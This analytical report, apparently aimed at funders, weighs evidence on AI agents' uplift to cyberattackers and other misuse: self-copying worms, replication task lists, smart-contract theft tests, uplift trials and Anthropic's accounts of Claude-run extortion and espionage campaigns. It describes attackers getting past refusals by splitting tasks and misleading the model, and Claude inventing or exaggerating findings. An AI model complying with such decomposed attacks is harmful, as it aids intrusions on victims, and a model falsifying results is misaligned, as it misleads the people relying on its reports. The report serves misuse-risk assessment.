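Even then, the devices would provide little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a fleet of about two million, comparable to the largest recent botnets, would do as much AI work as roughly 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 40 of these would cost about $100 to $160 an hour, so a criminal who wanted to run AI models would do better to rent them. Millions of hijacked devices have other uses, such as hiding where an attack comes from, but conventional malware can already hijack them.

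### What AI adds to conventional worms

Long before language models, worms could spread to each extra victim at almost no cost to the attacker. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. A funder might therefore reasonably ask what is new about AI agents that can copy themselves.

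WannaCry and NotPetya relied on a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, so a company that had installed the patch was much safer. When Guan and colleagues' AI worm reaches an unfamiliar machine, it can look for another weakness, including a poorly chosen password or a careless setting for which no patch exists. Until now, attackers have had to choose between a worm that reaches many machines with a fixed set of attacks and a skilled team that adapts to each target at great expense. An AI worm could reach many machines and adapt to each one, though the one that exists is slow and conspicuous.

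An attacker may be able to get most of this benefit without sending a model to every victim. Tom's Hardware suggests that conventional code could do the routine work and call an AI model only when something unexpected happens. Such a hybrid would be smaller, faster and harder to notice than a worm that carries its own weights. It might also score badly on a strict self-copying test, which requires a new copy of the model to answer requests.

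For a funder concerned with misuse, a better measure would be the number of new machines an agent brings under its operator's control per hour of human work, compared with a conventional worm released into the same network. Neither study made that comparison, so the results are much clearer evidence that copying is possible than that an attacker would gain from it.

### The 2023 list of replication tasks

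Copying is only part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which also requires a system to support itself. Hjalmar Wijk's 2023 notes on the ARA threshold included 18 sample tasks. Wijk expected almost any system capable of ARA to manage seven of them. The other 11 were borderline, and Wijk thought a system that could do even a few of those might deserve closer investigation.

Most of the list would look familiar to an employer or a police officer.

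| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing AI software | 9 | Installing a model on a rented server, fixing a bug in a browsing tool, fine-tuning a model |
| Accounts and infrastructure | 4 | Opening a cloud account with invented contact details, setting up a server that can't be linked to earlier accounts |
| Paid work for clients | 2 | Building a booking website for about $2,000 |
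| Attacks on people | 2 | Phishing for a student's login, making a website that infects its visitors |
| Research | 1 | Finding the email addresses of a company's new employees |

The nine software tasks are ordinary engineering. A gang that ran its own open-weight agents would need that work done, and delegating it would save a specialist's time. The research task is harmless by itself, but it could also be the first step in a fraud.

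Wijk's reason for including phishing applies equally to a human criminal who delegates to an agent. Because an agent's labour is cheap, it can do far more work on each target than a human scammer could, such as reading everything a person has posted before writing to them. Scammers who relied on sending the same message to thousands of people can then tailor every message.

Two of the tasks require the agent to direct human contractors. In one, the contractor designs a website. In the other, the contractor helps the agent get past the checks that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Wijk thought that a system able to hire and manage people could reach almost any goal by paying them to carry out the steps. A criminal could then give work to an agent that pays other people to do parts of it.

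### The parts a human attacker needs

A human criminal usually has some money and a legal identity already, so an agent's ability to get its own adds little. One task that Wijk considered well beyond the threshold was founding a company and raising at least $1 million without revealing that the founder was an AI. A human fraudster can attend the meetings, sign the contracts and open the bank account, and have the agent write the business plan and build the demonstration.

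Income, extra computing power and disposable accounts are still useful to a human attacker. A funder concerned only with misuse could therefore keep the tests of whether an agent can acquire these, and drop the tests of whether it can acquire starting money and a lasting identity of its own.

UK AISI's RepliBench suite makes this selection possible by scoring each part of replication separately. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families. UK AISI didn't consider the models it tested in 2025 a credible threat of self-replication, but that conclusion was about the complete sequence. A criminal could have learned very little from it about whether an agent could do one useful part.

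The required level of performance also differs, because a spy or saboteur may not care about profit. An agent that loses $1,000 on every break-in fails the ARA standard, yet a hostile government might consider that price very cheap.

### Agents that steal money

Anthropic's December 2025 study of smart contracts came close to measuring criminal income directly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules, and a flaw in the program can let a stranger take the money. The researchers tested agents on contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, using simulated copies of the blockchains so that no real money was stolen.

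The more informative results come from smart contracts that thieves attacked after the models' training data ended, because an agent might have read about earlier thefts during training. On these contracts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced attacks that stole $4.6 million in simulation.

The researchers then tested the agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476. That is a profit of $218, or about eight cents per contract. Theft would only just have covered its computing costs, and the calculation leaves out the thief's time and the difficulty of turning stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money.

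If the same search had cost half as much, the profit would have risen from $218 to almost $2,000. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a thief could probably do better now. However, the owners of the contracts can run the same search before launch and fix what they find.

Theft from smart contracts has a great advantage over most of Wijk's tasks as a measure of delegation, because software can immediately check whether the money has moved. A thief could search thousands of contracts without reading any of the failed attempts, and wouldn't need to convince a victim of a story or satisfy a client with a website. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a narrow kind of crime that is unusually easy to automate, but poor evidence about fraud in general, which usually requires persuading a person to pay.

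The smart-contract study is still more useful to a funder concerned only with misuse than a test of whether an agent can earn a living from freelance work. Both could show that an agent can support itself, but the smart-contract study also measures the harm in dollars, which makes it easy to compare with the cost of the attack.

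## Studies that include the human attacker

An agent's score on a hacking test is the same whether its user is a professional thief or a teenager, but the teenager may gain far more from using the agent. Someone concerned only with misuse would want to measure that gain, which researchers call uplift. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it.

Researchers estimate uplift in two main ways. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI. With enough participants, the two groups should be about equally skilled, so any large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. In a cost model, they break an attack into stages and estimate how much time and money AI would save at each one.

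### Hacking with a chatbot

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a hacking uplift trial commissioned by UK AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and gave the other half no AI. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. They attempted three chains of tasks, each making up a complete attack.

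On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimates of uplift were too uncertain to rule out chance. The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so the AI may have helped mainly by getting them started. The AI refused at least one request from half of the people who had it, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages to deal with the refusal.

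RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. RAND's prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the person in charge did little except deal with frozen processes. A funder who read only the trial's results when they came out in May would have badly underestimated what a novice could do by then.

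The retest used newer models and also replaced a chatbot with an agent, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The university contest that Tang and colleagues ran is better evidence about the switch to an agent. Autonomous agents and people using an AI assistant tried the same puzzles at about the same time, and the best agent beat all but one of the human teams. People using the assistant still had to run its commands and report the results back to it, which an agent does by itself.

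Less skilled hackers seem to gain more from agents, as the novices did from chatbots in RAND's trial. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used agents under human oversight. The teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human team solved more than the best team with agents. The contest wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways.

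In Tang and colleagues' contest, some participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot got competitive scores, while others who knew a fair amount about hacking but had little experience with AI solved few challenges. Experience with AI may matter less with newer agents, given how simple RAND's prompts were.

### Agents against professionals

Some researchers compare agents with the people they might replace. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems and report the weaknesses. They paid each tester $2,000 to examine a university network of about 8,000 machines and gave the same job to several agents. Two of these agents were versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built in which one model supervises others. The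 better version reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real. It came second overall, behind one of the professionals, on a score that combined technical difficulty and severity.

The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. But the $18 version finished seventh out of 15, and the version that finished second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

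Ten hours of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $182 and produced six real findings, or about $30 each. At $60 an hour, the professionals' findings would have cost about $87 each. However, five of the cheaper version's 11 reports were wrong, and someone would have to spend time identifying them. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. The $182 also excludes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, though a criminal might not use one.

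The scaffold made a large difference. With GPT-5 as its model, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, while the same model in OpenAI's Codex beat only two. Claude Code refused the job altogether, but ARTEMIS met no refusals when it used the same Claude model.

ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by starting another agent to investigate whenever a scan found something promising, with up to eight running at a time. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

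A person and an agent together might have done better than either alone. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was identifying what to look for, and an experienced hacker could have helped with that. But none of the professionals worked with an agent, so the study doesn't measure uplift. It shows roughly what an attacker could get by running an agent instead of hiring someone, on a network whose IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

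### When the work needs hands

An AI agent can carry out a network attack from start to finish, but it can't do hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

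Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

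So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is good evidence against an enormous effect from these models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

The participants could hand over some of the planning but none of the bench work. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is right and the person carries it out correctly, and a novice carries out a plan correctly one time in ten. Even with a perfect plan, the novice would have only a 10% chance of success. The mid-2025 models were also far from perfect planners, and often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show physical techniques.

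AI helped much more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The researchers also tested experts and the AI models by themselves, which is useful for studying delegation because it can show whether the person adds anything to what the model would have done alone.

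Neither experiment establishes what current models can do. Hong and colleagues gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Newer models make fewer planning mistakes, and laboratory equipment that an agent can operate would reduce the manual work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. As long as a person has to do the bench work, a long time horizon on software tasks is poor evidence of how much of a biological attack someone could delegate.

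### The cost of each stage

A cost model can cover attacks that no one could ethically stage with volunteers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's cost model, which is based on the concern that AI could sharply cut the cost of attack stages that used to require rare skills or months of work.

Researchers asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of work and other expenses for a typical Google security specialist without AI. The researchers then converted the days into money and averaged each stage's share of the total cost.

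| Stage of the attack | Average share of cost |
|---|---|
| Building the malicious tools | 36% |
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 8% |
| Communicating with the compromised machines | 6% |
| Installing the malware | 3% |

These shares put a limit on what AI can save by helping with one stage. If a stage accounts for a share w of the cost and AI removes a fraction r of it, then

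remaining cost = 1 − (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇).

If AI built the tools for free, 64% of an attack's cost would remain, so an attacker could afford about 1.6 attacks for the price of one. If AI also researched the target for free, that would rise to 2.2. An attacker could afford ten attacks for the price of one only if AI removed 90% of the cost of the whole operation. A model that excels at only one stage can't do this, so the largest savings depend on agents that can carry out most of an attack, which is the ability cyber ranges test.

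The estimate of r is the weak point. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, with a success rate of 30% on malware development and about 6% on exploiting weaknesses. A 30% success rate on malware challenges doesn't mean the model would save 30% of the work of building malware, and it might save almost none if the unsolved parts take most of the time. The 13 attacks were also among the most damaging in history, and everyday fraud probably needs much less custom software.

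Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went beyond cost to estimate harm. For each of nine kinds of attack, they used

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

This formula multiplies four numbers, so if AI increased each by half, the harm would be about five times as great.

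Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm from nine kinds of attack without AI. They then estimated how each number in those estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking challenges. Nine security experts estimated these changes for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and a language model playing several different experts estimated them for all nine kinds of attack. With AI as good as the best available in October 2025, the estimated harm rose for seven of the nine kinds. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in all seven.

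The simulated experts never chose the number of attempts as the main reason for a change in harm. Their stated reasons were that more attacks would draw police attention and require more infrastructure. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents matter mostly because they let one person attack many targets, since these were a model's guesses. On ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

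Their method also depends on agent tests, because the experts' estimates start from an AI's scores on hacking benchmarks. A funder who stopped paying for agent tests and relied on cost models would soon have no current results to put into the models.

### When trials and autonomy tests should agree

An autonomy test doesn't show what the attacker could have done anyway. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of completing a job without AI, and pₐ the agent's chance of completing it alone. If the attacker can run the agent, recognise a success and still do the job by hand when the agent fails, then

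uplift ≥ pₐ − p₀.

The two kinds of test should therefore nearly agree when the job is entirely digital, the attacker could rarely do it unaided, and the people in the trial have the same agent and let it do the job. The harder challenges in RAND's trial fit this description. Almost nobody could complete them, and Claude Code solved them all, so a new trial that gave novices Claude Code should show an uplift close to 100 percentage points.

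An agent's success rate should differ from the uplift it gives skilled attackers. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a task that a professional already completes 85% of the time, it may raise the professional's success rate by only five percentage points. It might still save the professional days of work, so a trial that measured only success rates would miss most of the benefit.

A trial can also understate what an agent could do alone because the participants don't know how to use it, because it refuses their requests, or because the models are out of date. Outdated models are a particular problem for trials because trials take so long. Participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session. A trial can show more than an autonomy test if experts take part, since they can give an agent the sort of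 hint that helped ARTEMIS.

The difference should be greatest when one person directs agents against many targets. If an agent needs less than one hour per target, an attacker with RAND's eight hours could run ten copies and attack at least 80 similar systems. An ordinary trial gives each participant one set of tasks, so it would record only the first success. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has helped keep states from carrying out sophisticated attacks at scale, and that agents will matter mainly because they ease that shortage.

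A trial could give every participant a week to attack a hundred simulated companies, then count how many each person broke into with and without agents. It would also need defenders, because 80 simultaneous attacks are much easier to notice than one. Anthropic has estimated uplift in real cases, but without a control group of similar attackers who had no AI.

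## The 2025 reports of attacks run largely by AI

Anthropic's evidence on real cases comes from its records of how people use its models. In 2025 it published accounts of two operations in which attackers delegated much of the work to Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. That is about one new victim every two days.

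The criminal directed Claude throughout, using a file of standing instructions and making further requests during the break-ins. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, reworked malicious software that security products had caught, and sorted the stolen records. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

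Setting a ransom takes the kind of judgment that agents tend to be worse at, but the criminal delegated some of it to Claude anyway. Anthropic reported the size of the demands but not of any payments, so we can't tell whether Claude was good at setting ransoms.

It is also hard to tell how closely the criminal supervised the work. In August, Anthropic said Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Jacob Klein, head of its threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November, Anthropic wrote of the same case that humans had remained "very much in the loop". These descriptions can all be true, since a person can direct every break-in and still let the agent choose how to carry it out. They do suggest that a count of the person's actions would describe their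 role better than words like "autonomous".

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic attempted such a count in its second account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, the company had detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

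The attackers had built a framework, in effect a scaffold, that connected Claude to ordinary security tools and split each attack among several copies of the model. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work and gave each copy only a piece that looked legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this kind of arrangement in their phishing example.

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

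| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and set Claude to work |
| Exploring the targets | Mapped the systems of several organisations at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Found flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
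| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage of the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

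The human operators may have done more work than "four to six decisions" suggests. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or told Claude to do more work. Klein said Claude didn't start testing a target's systems until a person had reviewed its list of them.

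### Two timed examples

Anthropic published working times for two stretches of the campaign. In one, Claude found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, broke in after a person approved, and began exploring the internal network. In the other, it searched a database and sorted what it found. If Claude worked for a hours and a person for h hours, then

human share of working time = h / (a + h).

| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share at the low ends | Human share at the high ends |
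|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Searching and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% |

These shares of roughly 3% to 5% are well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gave for the whole operation. At 10% to 20%, four hours of work by Claude would go with 27 to 60 minutes of human work rather than ten.

Part of the gap could come from which review times went with which run times. Anthropic gave ranges, and the shortest runs may have needed the longest reviews. Ten minutes of review for a one-hour run is a human share of 14%, as is 20 minutes for a two-hour run, while two minutes for a four-hour run is less than 1%.

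A more likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team testing models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that Claude had automated 80% to 90% of the campaign's tasks. His written testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The first timed example lists five tasks for Claude and one review by a person, so Claude did 83% of the tasks. The second lists nine steps for Claude and one review, so Claude did 90%. Both shares fall within Anthropic's range. But Anthropic said it had based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and it never described counting tasks this way.

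The examples also leave out some of the human work, such as choosing targets, checking doubtful results and dealing with attacks that failed. Anthropic didn't explain how it timed the operators. It has records of their use of Claude, but may not have been able to see a person spend an hour checking a stolen password with another tool.

The largest omission is probably the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

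### Hours of AI work are not hours of labour saved

In the timed examples, Claude worked 18 to 30 hours for every hour of human attention. That ratio doesn't show how much labour the attackers saved, because an agent can do a day of expert work in an hour or spend the hour on an approach that fails. Some of the time may also have gone on automatic scans, which a human hacker would leave running while doing something else.

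How much work the attackers saved depends on how long the same job would take a competent hacker with ordinary tools, which Anthropic's times don't measure. Suppose a person spends ten minutes reviewing a four-hour run. Each hour of review replaces 120 hours of expert work if the hacker would have needed 20 hours for the job, but only six if the hacker had good scripts and would have needed one hour.

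The closest thing to an estimate of labour saved is Graham's statement that one operator used Claude to do the work of a team of ten. Graham called this preliminary, and neither he nor Klein, who gave the same number, explained how Anthropic arrived at it. One manager with ten workers is 9% of the people involved, which is close to the lower end of the 10% to 20% range. But both estimates come from the same company looking at the same records, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

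A rough calculation suggests that each successful intrusion took between 48 minutes and 12 hours of human time. It assumes that "a handful" means five of the 30 targets, or one success per six targets, and that each target took four to six human decisions of two to 20 minutes each, or between eight minutes and two hours in total. Even 12 hours is very little work for access to a large company or a government agency.

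The time spent building the framework changes this a lot. If it took 500 hours, a figure invented for illustration, it would add 100 hours to each of five successes. With 300 targets and the same success rate, it would add only ten hours to each success. The attackers therefore had good reason to go after many organisations, and Anthropic's detection set them back mainly if it stopped them from using the framework again.

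### What the tests would have predicted

GTG-1002 is good evidence that an AI agent's success at long tasks with connected steps matters to real attackers. Claude had to use what it learned in one phase to choose its actions in the next, and it kept track of operations that lasted several days.

A cyber range would still have been a misleading guide in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months later, failed to finish the range The Last Ones in any of its ten attempts, yet GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations with an earlier model. A funder would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the range result that agents couldn't yet help much with attacks on company networks.

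One reason is that the attackers could try many targets and needed only a few successes. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of success on each attempt. In ten attempts on a range, it would have a 74% chance of failing every time. If it attacked 30 organisations, it would have a 60% chance of getting into at least one. Also, not all of GTG-1002's targets resembled the range, and stealing useful data doesn't always require control of the entire network.

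The other reason is that people reviewed Claude's work between phases, so they could stop a mistake in one phase from ruining the next. This supports treating an unassisted score as a minimum for what an agent can do under an expert's direction.

It is less clear which test of the model would have best predicted the attack, because Anthropic's account is ambiguous about whether Claude or the attackers' framework did the planning. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for other copies of itself, while in another, the framework's logic tracks the attack and decides when to move to the next phase. If Claude did most of the planning, tests of long tasks are the right ones to watch. If the attackers had written most of the plan into their code, a model good only at short tasks might have been enough, and a funder should worry more about how quickly other groups can get a similar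 framework.

The attackers in this campaign relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude. A test of whether an agent can combine common tools over many steps therefore resembles this case more than a test of whether it can invent a new kind of attack. This may not hold for better-defended targets, since most of the attempted intrusions failed.

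Anthropic did not describe any self-copying. The attackers ran extra copies of Claude through a large network of accounts, and Claude's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. This required many accounts and a way to hide where the connections came from. Replication tests cover both, but according to Graham's testimony, they came from the attackers rather than the model. Anthropic could ban the accounts, a risk that attackers using an open-weight model would not have faced. It detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent another ten days finding and banning accounts.

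There is also little evidence of long, unattended persistence, which would be very valuable to delegate. Claude created a hidden account for later use on one victim's system, but the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for the longer operation. Klein said that the usage logs recorded activity mostly from nine to six, with none at weekends. An agent that finishes a job at seven in the evening has to wait until morning for approval, so the attackers may have lost many hours of possible work by needing a person at each step, even though each review took minutes.

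### The cost of false claims

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular, a firm that works with AI companies, concluded in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that checking Claude's results had slowed the campaign.

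Some of these claims, such as that a password works, are easy to check. Deciding whether a stolen document is secret, or useful to an intelligence service, takes someone who knows the subject. An agent that judges nine documents in ten correctly may save almost no time if an analyst has to reread them all to find the errors.

Most autonomy tests don't measure the time an attacker would lose to an agent's false reports. The testers know what counts as success, so software can reject a false claim immediately, and the agent scores zero whether it admits failure or claims success. An attacker can deal with an admitted failure in seconds but might need an hour to deal with a convincing false report. Lin and colleagues counted false reports in their study of penetration testing, but Anthropic published no such rate for GTG-1002, so we can't tell how much of the human effort was spent correcting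 Claude.

### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little to support its claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the company had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attackers. He added that existing defences could already detect the techniques. In an article kept by the AI Incident Database, he said the attackers weren't inventing anything new.

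Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but listed what was missing, including "how often humans had to intervene" and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Both facts are needed to measure delegation, because without them it is uncertain how much human time the campaign took and how much the attackers gained from using AI.

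The 80–90% figure drew the most doubt. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, considered the operation a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy.

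Anthropic's argument for the figure gives them some reason for doubt. It argued that the operation's speed, with thousands of requests at the peak and often several per second, proved that the AI was working autonomously. A person can't type that fast, so the requests must have been automated. But conventional software can send requests just as fast, and the attackers had written a good deal of it, so speed alone doesn't show which decisions Claude made and which were built into the framework. Anthropic's web summary also misstated the speed at first as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.

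Other critics questioned the whole account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, a founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Tentler wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

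Anthropic stood to gain from publicizing the campaign. It used the campaign to argue that defenders need AI models such as Claude, and Graham cited it in Congress to support restricting China's access to advanced chips. But the company also disclosed that attackers had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed, that most of the break-ins failed, and that its model made things up. Anthropic's interest in publicity is a good reason to distrust its adjectives and rounder numbers, but weak evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

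Lin and colleagues' experiment seems to weaken Tentler's objection. Claude refused the job in Claude Code but not in the researchers' own scaffold, so attackers with a custom framework could well have got more help from Claude than a security professional who just asked for it. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm any of its details.

### Anthropic's evidence and what came later

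In response to the complaint about missing indicators, Klein said that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies, and that Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Several outside groups therefore had at least some of the material needed to check the story. This is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, but it helps the public only if one of those groups reports what it found.

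Within a day of the announcement, SC Media noted that major disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from government agencies and victims and analysis by independent researchers. At the time, independent agencies had not confirmed that China was responsible, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

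Graham gave Anthropic's reasons for the attribution under oath in December. The network that hid the attackers' connections contained technical evidence of a link to China, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, so the technical evidence matters most, but Anthropic has kept most of it private. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was strange for a Chinese state group to use a closely watched American model, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed.

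The attribution affects what we can conclude about delegation. If a well-funded state group built the framework, the campaign shows how far skilled people can extend their own work with AI, but it is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could now do the same. The novices' results in RAND's later retest are better evidence for that claim.

Official and technical bodies have since described the campaign, but they rely mostly on Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which announced the December hearing, called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious label than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated". MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, also lists the campaign, under the title *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*.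 The entry cites the same reference for every technique, apparently Anthropic's own report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

For a funder concerned with misuse, how long Claude can work between human decisions matters more than the exact percentage of the work it does. Even if Claude did only half the work, a person who can leave it alone for several hours can run several intrusions at once. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the worrying part was how far the AI coordinated them. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked this way.

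## Records of banned accounts and later campaigns

A few notable operations can't show how common this kind of delegation is. Anthropic's broadest evidence comes from ordinary account bans. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics (broad aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data) and hundreds of techniques (specific ways to achieve them). The matching produced 13,873 observations.

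| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

The last row is closest to what a cyber range tests. Many of these people may never have broken into a network, and some who did may have continued by hand or with another company's model, so the low figure doesn't show that Claude was bad at this work. Still, most of them used Claude for programming, which general software tests measure more directly than ranges do.

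Four in five of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these people could delegate work to an agent. But Guru and colleagues don't report how long Claude worked between instructions, so someone who asked for one short script counts the same in the table as someone who left an agent building tools all night.

### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible damage. They added the ratings because multiplying them would reduce the score to zero whenever one element was missing, as with someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score ranks accounts by how much they should worry defenders, and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

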